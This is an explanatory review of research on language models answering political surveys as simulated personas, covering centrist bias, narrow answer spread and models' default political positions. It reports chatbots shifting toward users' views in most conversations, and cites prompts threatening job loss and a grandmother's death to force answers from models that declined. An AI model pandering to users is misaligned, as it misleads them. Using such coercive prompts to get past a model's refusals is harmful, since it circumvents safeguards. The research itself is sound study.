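# Centrist bias and low variance in political opinions generated by language models, and why raising the sampling temperature does not restore diversity

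## How a language model is made to answer a political survey

Silicon sampling means having a language model answer a survey many times, each time as a different described person, and treating the answers as a sample of a population. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it expressing people's opinions, so a model told to answer as a retired farmer or a student in Warsaw will give plausible answers for that person. This takes minutes and costs far less than hiring interviewers. Researchers use the answers to try out questionnaires, and companies sell them as market and opinion research. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) describes several startups and hundreds of research papers devoted to silicon sampling.

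Language models' answers to political surveys tend to cluster on middle or typical positions and differ from one another less than people's answers do, and a model asked the same question again often gives the same answer. Many models have a setting called the sampling temperature, which flattens (above 1) or sharpens (below 1) the probabilities from which the software draws the next word. Raising it makes the answers vary more, but not in the way people's answers do.

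How much this matters depends on what a poll is for. Recht separates polls that forecast something countable, such as an election result, from polls that measure opinion. A forecaster can use any model that predicts the right number, but someone who wants to know how divided a country is, or whether young Catholics disagree among themselves, needs the whole distribution of answers.

### One question, from prompt to recorded number

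*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) includes a complete prompt. Its personas, the descriptions that tell the model whom to answer as, are based on real participants in the European Social Survey. The example is a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town, with 14 years of education and a paid job, who is coping on her present income. Another 21 lines describe her values. For example, treating people equally is "very much like me", while being rich is only "a little like me". These lines are followed by a question about how worried she is about climate change, five options from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried", and an instruction to return one of them word for word and nothing else.

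The model now computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an invented example, "Somewhat" gets 0.80, "Very" 0.15, "Extremely" 0.02 and "Not" 0.03. Any of the first three words settles the answer. "Not" leaves two options open, so the probability of "not very worried" is the probability of "Not" multiplied by the probability that "very" comes next. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token instead. Suchecki and Florès ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0. Users can't change the temperature of their other model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

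A short program matches the returned text to the list of options and stores a code, here 3 for "somewhat worried" on a scale from 1 to 5. Text that matches no option counts as missing, as did 18 of Gemini's 210,000 answers and one of GPT-5-mini's. The data file keeps only the code, so a reader can't tell whether the 3 came from a probability of 0.80 or 0.34.

Suchecki and Florès repeated this for 14,000 personas and 15 questions, with a separate call for each question and no memory between calls. The combined codes have the same format as the data file of an ordinary survey. Each row is a synthetic respondent, meaning one described person and the answers the model generated for them, and an analyst can compute percentages and averages from the rows as usual.

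Treating that file as a sample assumes that each call is a random draw from the answers that people matching the persona would give. If 80% of women like the one in Poland are somewhat worried, a hundred calls should produce about eighty "somewhat worried" answers and twenty others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) state this assumption and then dispute it in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Suchecki and Florès also doubt that models work this way. They compare the model to a judge who looks at a few cues in a profile and estimates what such a person would say. If asked about the same woman a hundred times, the judge would give the most common answer, "somewhat worried", every time, and the results would leave out the 20% of women who feel differently.

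### Argyle and colleagues and "algorithmic fidelity"

The term silicon sampling comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They started from an awkward fact about the training text, which is that internet users are not a cross-section of any electorate. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory, their word for a persona. The share of a population that votes a certain way is then

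P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B,

which is the probability of the vote given the backstory, weighted by how common the backstory is. A model left to itself supplies both factors, and it gets P(B) wrong. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, later gave an idea of how wrong, by asking GPT-3.5 to draw random samples of 200 Americans. One such sample was 21% Black, against 12% in the census, and contained nobody older than 70. Silicon sampling takes P(B) from a real representative survey instead, and leaves only P(V | B) to the model.

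Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each participant they wrote a first-person paragraph giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and a few other facts, and ended it with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They read GPT-3's probabilities for the next token, so it did not have to generate any text. They added up the probabilities of "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and similar forms, did the same for Clinton, and rescaled the two sums to add to 1. The probability of a Republican vote averaged 0.391 for 2012, when a proportion of 0.404 of the human respondents reported one. For 2016 the figures were 0.432 and 0.477, and for 2020 they were 0.472 and 0.412. To compare person by person, the researchers counted any probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote. These votes agreed with the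 reported ones in 85 to 89% of cases, depending on the year.

They believed they had found a property they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it.

1. Readers cannot tell the generated texts from human ones.
2. Readers can infer the persona's traits from the answer.
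3. The answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. The links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

None of these directly tests whether people who share a backstory disagree as much as they should. Argyle and colleagues still expected the overall distribution of answers to match the human one in a large enough sample, though they did not claim to reproduce individuals. Most of the later criticism tests that expectation.

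The cut at 0.50 hides some of the problem, because a persona with a 0.55 chance of voting Republican and one with a 0.97 chance are both counted as Republican voters. This does no harm among strong partisans, for whom the votes agreed 97% of the time. Among pure independents in 2020, agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance. Zhou and colleagues also report a follow-up by other researchers in which GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from the original level of over 90% to slightly over 60% once the persona no longer included party and ideology. Much of the early success therefore seems to have come from including these two traits, which nearly gave away the answer.

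*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) still uses algorithmic fidelity, the measure earlier applied to GPT-3, to test a fast and a slow procedure on GPT-5.4. The fast procedure did at least as well as the slow one, but the samples from both diverged meaningfully from the human sample.

### Three ways of collecting the answer

Reading probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues did, is one way to get a survey answer from a model. The software framework *QSTN* (2025) offers three families of methods.

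Token-probability methods read the model's probabilities for the answer options directly, so one call yields a full distribution. But commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens (OpenAI's returns twenty), so an unlikely option may get no number. A chat model may also begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token is not one of the options.

Restricted generation makes the model return one of the listed options, either through instructions alone, as in the Polish example, or with software that blocks every other token. The analyst can ask the model to reason before it chooses, or to write a list giving a probability for each option instead of choosing one. Researchers call such a list a verbalized distribution.

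In open generation, the model answers in free prose and researchers then classify the answer, often with a second call to the same model. This resembles how people use chatbots, but it takes far more computing time.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight variants of these methods on ten models and four American and German surveys, generating 32 million answers. The method made a large difference. Restricted generation did best at matching individual respondents, verbalized distributions came closest to the spread of answers within subgroups, and token probabilities often did badly at both. Token probabilities also gave less consistent answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across versions and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token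 probabilities and 0.74 with restricted choice. Token probabilities may have done badly partly because these models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had further training to follow instructions and please users, which GPT-3 in the original study had not had.

Their prompts for collecting a single answer tell the model to respond with "the most probable answer option". A model that follows this instruction perfectly will give every persona the most common answer in its group, so the data cannot show disagreement within the group, however much the model has learned about it. Some of the low variance in this literature therefore comes from models following instructions. This cannot explain all of it, because Suchecki and Florès asked only for an answer from the persona's perspective and also got narrow results.

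The way answers are recorded also affects the distribution for a subgroup. Ahnert and colleagues calculate this distribution by averaging over the subgroup's members, counting a single recorded answer as a probability of 1 for that option. If a model gives party X a probability of 0.6 and party Y 0.4 for each of ten personas, averaging the probabilities gives a group split of 60 to 40. If only each persona's most likely answer is recorded, all ten votes go to X, even though the model is the same.

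An analyst also makes choices before any of these steps. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examines four: the model, the temperature or level of reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the presentation of the answer scales. A finding that language models give narrow answers is always about some combination of these settings, which is worth checking.

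### Four meanings of "centrist"

Researchers who call a model's answers centrist may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can be evidence against another.

They may mean that the model picks the scale midpoint, the middle option on the answer sheet. "Somewhat worried" is a midpoint, as is "neither agree nor disagree" or 50 out of 100. Analysts sometimes put midpoints into the data themselves. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss questionnaire whose four options score 0, 25, 75 and 100. No model could choose the middle, because there was none, but Barmettler entered a 50 wherever a reply was unreadable. (The main result held with other fill-in values.)

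"Centrist" may also refer to the ideological centre, a position between the main parties of a given country. Barmettler also had models vote on real Swiss referenda, where the only answers are yes and no, so no vote could be a midpoint. Most of the models still agreed best with the recommendations of Die Mitte and the FDP, parties of the centre and centre-right, which makes their voting records centrist in this sense. Unlike the midpoint of a five-point scale, the ideological centre varies by country.

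Or they may mean that the model gives the typical answer of a population or group, as the judge in Suchecki and Florès does. Such answers can be far from moderate, because the typical answer of a strong Republican is strongly Republican. The model will sound as extreme or as mild as the persona it is given, but the sample will still lack variety because everyone with the same description gives the same answer.

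Finally, a centrist score may be an average of strong views that cancel out. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked models 46 policy questions and, in one analysis, scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1. A model that gives 23 of each averages 0, even though none of its answers is moderate. Voters can also score as moderate because they have no opinions, because they have middling opinions, or because they hold strong opinions on both sides. Political scientists still dispute which reason is most common. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that language models appear moderate overall largely because their strong views cancel out. Mistral Large, for instance, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on policing.

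### Why the mean can be right and the spread wrong

Variance is the usual measure of how much answers differ: the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, or SD. When the people in a sample fall into groups with a shared persona, the law of total variance splits the variance exactly in two. In words, total variance equals between-persona variance plus within-persona variance. In symbols, with Y for the answer and B for the persona,

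Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | B]) + E[Var(Y | B)].

E[Y | B] is the average answer of people with persona B, so the between-persona term measures how far apart the group averages are. The within-persona term is the average disagreement among people with the same persona.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Six people, three rural and three urban, rate from 0 to 10 whether immigrants make the country a worse or a better place to live. One model, asked to answer as each person, gives the average answer of that person's group. A second model also gives everyone in a group the same answer, but it caricatures the groups by exaggerating the difference between them.

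| | Rural answers | Urban answers | Mean | Between-persona variance | Within-persona variance | Total variance | Variance ratio | SD ratio | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6, 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2.58 |
| Averaging model | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Caricaturing model | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1 |

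All three means are 5. The overall mean depends only on the group averages, so it doesn't change when a model removes the disagreement within a group. It also doesn't change when a model moves one group down as far as it moves the other up, because the errors cancel. A newspaper that reported the mean would miss both errors. A campaign looking for people who rate immigration at 7 or higher would find that a third of the real respondents qualify, compared with none of the averaging model's and half of the caricaturing model's.

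The variance ratio divides the variance of the generated answers by that of the human answers, and the SD ratio does the same with standard deviations. Both equal 1 when the spreads are equal. Otherwise they differ, because the SD ratio is the square root of the variance ratio. For the averaging model, a variance ratio of 0.14 and an SD ratio of 0.38 describe the same shortfall. Studies report one or the other, and a reader who mixes them up will badly misjudge how narrow the answers are. Both ratios measure only total spread, so they can miss a lack of variation among respondents with the same persona. The caricaturing model's total spread is wider than the human one, although no two of its respondents with the same persona ever disagree.

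Entropy measures spread without using distances. If p is the share of answers that fall on an option, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when every answer is the same and highest when all options are equally common. The two models in the table have the same entropy because each splits its answers evenly over two options, even though 2 and 8 are further apart than 4 and 6. Entropy therefore suits options with no natural order, such as parties, and repeated runs of one prompt. Jang and colleagues sent identical prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o fifty times each and found an average entropy of 9% of the maximum for five options, about the same as a 97% to 3% split between two answers. In 57% of the persona–question pairs, all fifty answers were the same.

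Recht's complaint about the field is, in these terms, a complaint about the within-persona part: the models can match how groups answer on average, and inside each made-up category of person there is no diversity. Suchecki and Florès put figures on it. Averaged over their 15 questions, the variance ratio was 0.872 for Gemini and 0.615 for GPT-5-mini. They then used a regression to predict the answers from the persona's attributes, and split each total into a part that the persona explains and a remainder. With human variance set to 1:

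| | Explained by the persona | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The total variation in Gemini's answers is close to that in people's, but the persona accounts for more than three times as much variation as it does among people, and the remaining variation is less than a third of the human amount. GPT-5-mini's answers vary less overall, and the persona again accounts for a disproportionate share of the variation.

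The remainder is an imperfect estimate of within-persona variance. With 31 attributes per persona, hardly any two people have the same description, so the researchers had to estimate the split because they couldn't observe it. For the models, the estimate is probably too high. Gemini ran at temperature 0, where the same persona should get nearly the same answer every time, so its true within-persona variance must be close to zero. Most of its 0.255 presumably depends on the persona in ways too complex for the regression to capture.

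## Where models stand when asked for their own political opinions

A persona never covers everything a survey asks about. When the description gives a model nothing to go on, the model most likely answers as it would with no persona. Researchers have collected these default answers for years, mostly out of concern for voters who ask chatbots for advice, and have usually found that they lean left of centre. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) still reports a similar result for Denmark. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular models a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, and all of them landed at the centre or to the left of it. Other recent studies place the models in the centre or find that their position depends on the questions.

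### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 Swiss referendums

Smartvote is a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates by comparing their answers to 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put these questions to 72 models in German, with arguments for and against each proposal, and kept the 66 models that answered enough of them. Barmettler then compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of the Swiss parliament.

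Barmettler drew a political map from the politicians' answers alone, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of answers varies most. The map's main direction ran from left to right, with the parties in nearly the order that political scientists give them. When Barmettler placed the 66 models on the map, they all fell in one small region to the left of parliament's average, nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. Along the left-right direction, the models were less spread out than the members of four of the six parties. American and Chinese models did not differ detectably, and neither did open and closed ones.

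Barmettler also compared the models with one another directly. Among 19 leading models, one from each of 19 families, the average pair agreed 92.3%, against 88.6% for two politicians of the same party. These percentages need some unpacking. On the questionnaire's scale, where "rather yes" counts as 75 and "yes" as 100, the score is

agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²).

The score squares differences, so small disagreements barely lower it. If one member of a pair answered "yes" and the other "rather yes" to every question, the pair would still score 93.75%. On the answer scale, 92.3% corresponds to a typical difference of about 28 points and 88.6% to about 34, so models from competing companies are modestly more alike than party colleagues are. Barmettler treats the comparison as descriptive because the pairs overlap and one unusual model lowers the scores of 18 pairs at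 once.

On the Smartvote questionnaire, most models agreed more with the Social Democrats and the Greens than with parties further right. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a yes or no on each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of them, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, the average model had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referendums it agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. For each model, Barmettler also calculated the rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with it, where −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right. The average correlation rose from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referendums, and each of the eight models' correlations rose.

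Barmettler prefers the explanation that Smartvote asks about principles, whereas a referendum is about a specific bill with costs attached. That is only partly convincing, since Smartvote's question about a 4,000-franc minimum wage is already quite specific. A simpler mechanism explains the results of at least two models, xAI's Grok, which approved 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral's model, which approved 8. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a model that rejects nearly every proposal will agree with them less, whatever its politics. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, which looks like caution about change and reveals little about whether it leans left or right.

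The models may also look centrist because they remember the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, many of which the press had covered before its training ended. Barmettler argues that remembering results can't explain which party a model agrees with, but it could well do so, because parties near the centre tend to be on the winning side of majority votes. The models did about as well on referendums held after their release as on earlier ones, which is evidence against this explanation, but there were only eight later referendums for each of the two models Barmettler reports in detail.

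### Thirty-one models next to American politicians and voters

*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with three groups of Americans. The models voted on bills that had come before Congress, ruled on 59 Supreme Court cases, and answered the 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. The prompts included a thin persona ("Pretend you are a U.S. voter") with no party, age or region.

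How moderate the models looked depended on the comparison group. They fell clearly between the two parties in Congress on the main dimension of partisan politics, but Democrats and Republicans there hardly overlap, so a wide range of positions between them counts as moderate. Compared with ordinary voters, even the most conservative models were to the left of the average woman in the survey and only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

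The researchers concluded from scores on individual topics that a seemingly moderate model holds strong views that cancel out. The models leaned conservative on different topics: Mistral Nemo on gun control and police, DeepSeek on government spending, Llama on abortion, and Grok on climate.

By their own measure of inconsistency, the offsetting often appears to be partial. The measure is the variance of each model's answers, scored +1 or −1 as before. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every answer falls on the same side. The median voter scored about 0.8, equivalent to 28% of answers going against the voter's usual side. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, equivalent to 18%, and the most common value among the models was close to theirs, so a typical model gave fewer than one answer in five against its usual side. The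 description fits models like the two that were less consistent than the median voter well, but it fits GPT-4o badly because GPT-4o was close to strong Democrats, or to the left of them, on nearly every topic.

The answer format also limits what "extreme" can mean here, because the models could reply only "Support" or "Oppose". A model that leans slightly towards gun rights on every question about guns gets the same score as one that leans heavily, so the data show which way a model leans on each topic but not how strongly.

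### How a narrow cluster and offsetting views fit together

The Swiss cluster shows how little the models differ from one another, while the American result shows how much a single model's answers change direction from topic to topic. Both can be true of the same models. For example, if two models both answer in favour of higher welfare benefits and longer prison sentences, they agree with each other and each averages out at the centre of a left–right scale, although neither has given a moderate answer.

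Barmettler's results show a mild version of this. The models were significantly to the left of parliament in 9 of 13 policy areas, but not in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. Their overall centre-left position averages all 13 areas.

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) asked nine models to take a side on 107 American controversies, not all of them political, and repeated each question in several neutral wordings. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time, which an average over all the issues would hide.

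Aldahoul and colleagues found wide variation between models, but Barmettler found hardly any. The two studies used different questions from different countries, and the American sample included very small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, the most conservative of the 31 models compared with Congress and the Supreme Court. Nobody has run both sets of questions on the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the politics they were asked about.

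### Do forced choices create the positions?

Both studies made the models choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected to this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, arguing that a side taken only under pressure is poor evidence of a political view. They used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given this quiz to language models, 10 had told the model to pick one of the four answers.

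Röttger and colleagues first tested the models without that instruction. Four of the ten models, three of them from OpenAI, gave no usable answers, and the most compliant of the ten failed to answer about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model can't express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, and only 6 were outright refusals. Developers train many chatbots to behave like this, so even-handedness was the models' normal behaviour, but the quiz had no answer option for it.

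The researchers next tried four ways of forcing an answer. The most drastic told the model that if it didn't answer, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 answered in response to most of these prompts. GPT-4 still didn't answer in nearly all cases, and the Llama 2 models answered when given plain instructions but stopped when the prompts included threats.

The answers that Röttger and colleagues did get from the models changed with small changes in wording. They asked the same questions with ten slightly different openings, at temperature 0. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model's did so on 14. Changing the opening could move a model further across the quiz's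 political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Finally, they asked for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the quiz but mostly disagreed in prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing in the quiz to mostly agreeing in prose on any proposition. The quiz format seems to have pushed these models towards agreeing, whatever the proposition was.

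Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tested whether any positions survive such rewording. They took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries and wrote three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite of each. They also swapped the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. Their largest model, Llama 2 70B, answered paraphrases as consistently as a small group of students. The models handled negation less well. Someone who agrees that a tax should rise ought to disagree that it should not rise. On a scale where −1 means the answer always flips and 0 is chance, the students scored −0.69 and the best models only −0.36. Many "agree" answers were evidently responses to something other than the policy.

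Ceron and colleagues then kept only the statements on which a model had passed every test. On these, the larger models favoured a bigger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, which are mostly left-wing positions, but also law and order, a right-wing one. They took no clear side on migration. This is a weaker form of the pattern that Aldahoul and colleagues describe, and chance effects of wording can't easily explain it.

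All the models in these two studies are several generations old. Barmettler cites a 2026 audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in political scores and the phrasing under 2%. But some current models still answer inconsistently. In the referendum test, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time, while Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time. Barmettler's prompts also still forced a choice, demanding one of the listed answers and nothing else. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined so often that it was excluded from both parts of the study, so the averages cover only models that usually answered.

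Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, avoided the forced choice by giving six models writing tasks like those users give them, such as an essay or a short blog post. They combined 107 policy proposals from voting advice websites with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), which produced 148,302 texts. They then compared the stances in the texts with the positions of the eight parties in the Swedish parliament. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

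Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as centrism and quotes Bruinsma saying that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle". The paper makes a more cautious claim. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, came closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. This does not show that the models are centrist. Neutral writing alone could produce the result, because a text that argues neither side is equally far from a party that says yes and a party that says no.

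### Simulated partisans and the model's default view

Silicon sampling depends on how much a model's default view affects its answers when it plays someone else. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated debates in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater was told only "You are an American". The debaters took turns, and after each round the researchers privately asked them to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The third debater's ratings served as the model's default view. The researchers ran every debate 40 times with different characters. The main results come from GPT-3.5.

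The default debater hardly moved, and the partisans drifted towards it. On illegal immigration its view was between those of the two parties, so both sides moved towards the middle. On the other three topics its view was close to the Democratic one, and the Republicans moved a lot while the Democrats moved little. The partisans also drifted this way when the default debater took no part. Even two Republican debaters became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme, as Hobolt and colleagues found with Labour and Conservative supporters in England.

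A further experiment showed that the model's default view influenced the partisans it simulated. Taubenfeld and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 answers that it had written as a Republican. This moved its default view to the right, and the simulated debaters' views moved with it, although their life stories had not changed. A simulated debate that ends in the middle may therefore reflect only the model's default view.

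In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* published a test based on a similar idea. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the test, writes in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, gave half of them opinions taken from survey data, and had them discuss politics with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch concluded that chatbots "nudge people away from the most extreme positions" on both the left and the right, and that social media does the opposite.

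By Rosen-Birch's account, Burn-Murdoch did not measure how far the users moved. He calculated it:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position.

If a chatbot always answers 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the formula moves a hardliner at 0 to 0.8 and one at 10 to 8.8. Whatever the chatbot's position, if it is the same for everyone, the formula shrinks the spread of opinion to an SD ratio of 0.8, or a variance ratio of 0.64. Because the formula guarantees this convergence, the test can only show where the chatbots' replies lie and whether they vary with the user. Rosen-Birch adds that the 20% weight comes from a study of models that were instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots.

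The formula also narrows opinion much less if chatbots tell people what they want to hear, because a hardliner at 10 who gets a reply near 10 stays near 10. In *AI Pandering* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with simulated users who had political personas but never stated their ideology. In 60 to 90% of the conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view, and it adapted most to users with extreme views.

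Both tests used simulated users, which the debates show can be unreliable. Aldahoul and colleagues tested the effect on about 1,500 real people. Participants who had discussed a policy with a chatbot for at least three minutes were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's answer than participants who hadn't. The researchers had chosen chatbots with extreme views on each topic, so the influence was away from the middle.

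### Which kind of "centrist"

The Swiss referendum votes are the best evidence that models sit at the ideological centre of a country's politics. They cover six or seven models after excluding Grok, and perhaps Mistral's model, for habitually voting no. The Swedish texts are consistent with the same reading but don't establish it. Aldahoul and colleagues support the claim that models are centrist on average, with a moderate overall score that hides one-sided answers, but only in comparison with a polarised Congress.

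Hardly any of this evidence concerns the scale midpoint, because the Swiss and American questions didn't offer one. The closest result is the even-handed prose that Röttger and colleagues got when they stopped requiring an answer. The debates support none of the four senses, since the characters moved towards the model's default view wherever it lay, and the movement reported in the *Financial Times* test was an assumption of the test. A model without a persona has no group to be typical of, so testing whether models give a group's typical answer requires comparing personas with real respondents.

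## Generated and human answers compared question by question

A feeling thermometer asks survey respondents to rate a group, such as Republicans or Muslims, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 for neither. Political scientists use it to measure how much Americans dislike the opposing political side. In *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) describe asking GPT-3.5, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, sixteen of these questions. The model answered as each of 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies. The main persona included the participant's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The researchers generated thirty sets of answers per participant at a temperature of 1, for a total of 3.6 million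 ratings.

### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

Every generated mean fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, and the groups came out in nearly the same order from coldest to warmest. One standard deviation is a wide margin, though, because people's answers to these questions vary so much.

The generated ratings were on average only 40% as variable as the human ones. Bisbee and colleagues work in standard deviations (SDs), so this is probably an SD ratio of 0.40, or a variance ratio of 0.16. An earlier run with a shorter persona gave an SD ratio of about 0.31 among people of the same race and party. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, Geng, He and Trotta (2024) compared millions of simulations with the European Social Survey. They also expected generated answers to vary less than human ones, and designed a new measure of agreement partly for that reason.

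A narrow spread misleads anyone who uses generated answers to plan a real survey. Bisbee and colleagues worked out how many partisans a pollster would have to interview to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side. The number needed is proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ size of the change)².

In the human data, the standard deviation was 31.4 and the change was 7.8 points, so the squared ratio of the two is 16.2. In ChatGPT's answers, they were 16.1 and 12.5, so the squared ratio is 1.7. A pollster relying on ChatGPT's answers would estimate that 33 interviews give a 99% chance of detecting the change, when about 300 are needed. The smaller spread in ChatGPT's answers accounts for a factor of 3.8 in this error, and the exaggerated change for a further factor of 2.6.

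The researchers also ran the same regressions on both sets of answers to estimate how much ratings differ between, say, older and younger people who are alike in every other recorded respect. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the two sets, and 32% of those had the opposite sign, so an analyst would have drawn the reverse conclusion. The coefficients for ideology matched best, while those for age matched poorly. Among otherwise similar people, older Americans were no colder towards the Democratic Party than younger ones in 2016 and, if anything, warmer in 2020, but ChatGPT's older personas were colder in both years.

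The low spread also makes weak relationships look certain. Being registered to vote made a marginally significant difference to the ratings of one group out of eleven in the 2020 human data, but a significant difference for nine in the generated data.

### Partisans who dislike each other too much

Although ChatGPT's answers varied too little overall, its simulated Democrats and Republicans were too far apart. In the first run, in April 2023, the average rating for a given type of person was 4.88 times as far from the neutral 50 as it was among real people, and the gap between ratings of the two parties was about 6.5 times too large. Those multiples exaggerate the problem because, as Bisbee and colleagues point out, a ratio becomes huge when the human gap is close to zero, which is common among people who like both groups about equally. In the later run with the full persona, the partisan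 differences from the human averages were 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale, which is still a lot. ChatGPT thus resembles the caricaturing model in the invented example about immigration, with groups too far apart and too little disagreement inside each.

A reviewer suggested that the model might have learned the exaggeration from people, who tend to think their political opponents are more extreme than they really are. A prompt beginning "You are" could lead the model to describe a Republican as others imagine one. The researchers therefore wrote the persona in the first person ("I am a 24 year old…"). This reduced the exaggeration but made the answers less accurate for nearly every group.

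The exaggeration also shrank when the researchers sent the original prompt again in July 2023. The June answers had been close to April's, but OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer. Between April and July, 48% of the ratings rose and 27% fell, some by as much as 50 points. April and July ratings still correlated across the whole sample, but the correlation was practically zero among personas of the same party, so party was the only persona trait that affected both sets of ratings in the same way. Bisbee and colleagues moved the result on partisan extremity from their main findings to the supplement because it varied so much from run to run. The result is good evidence that a model can exaggerate political division, but it is a poor guide to how much models do so in general.

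In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings of liberals and conservatives varied less than people's, but its ratings of the two parties varied more.

### A bias with no fixed direction

Numbers from 0 to 100 might be an unusually hard format for a language model, so Bisbee and colleagues also tried worded scales from the 2016 International Social Survey Programme. These personas did not specify a party or ideology. When asked about cuts in government spending, most of the American personas split between "in favour" and "against" rather than choosing "neither in favour nor against", and their answers had no discernible relation to those of the people they were based on. The personas almost unanimously supported government funding for job-creation projects. With neutral answers counted as support, the model matched 92% of the people who supported the projects and 5% of those who opposed them. It gave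 effectively the same answer for every persona when asked whether protesters and revolutionaries should be free to hold meetings or publish books.

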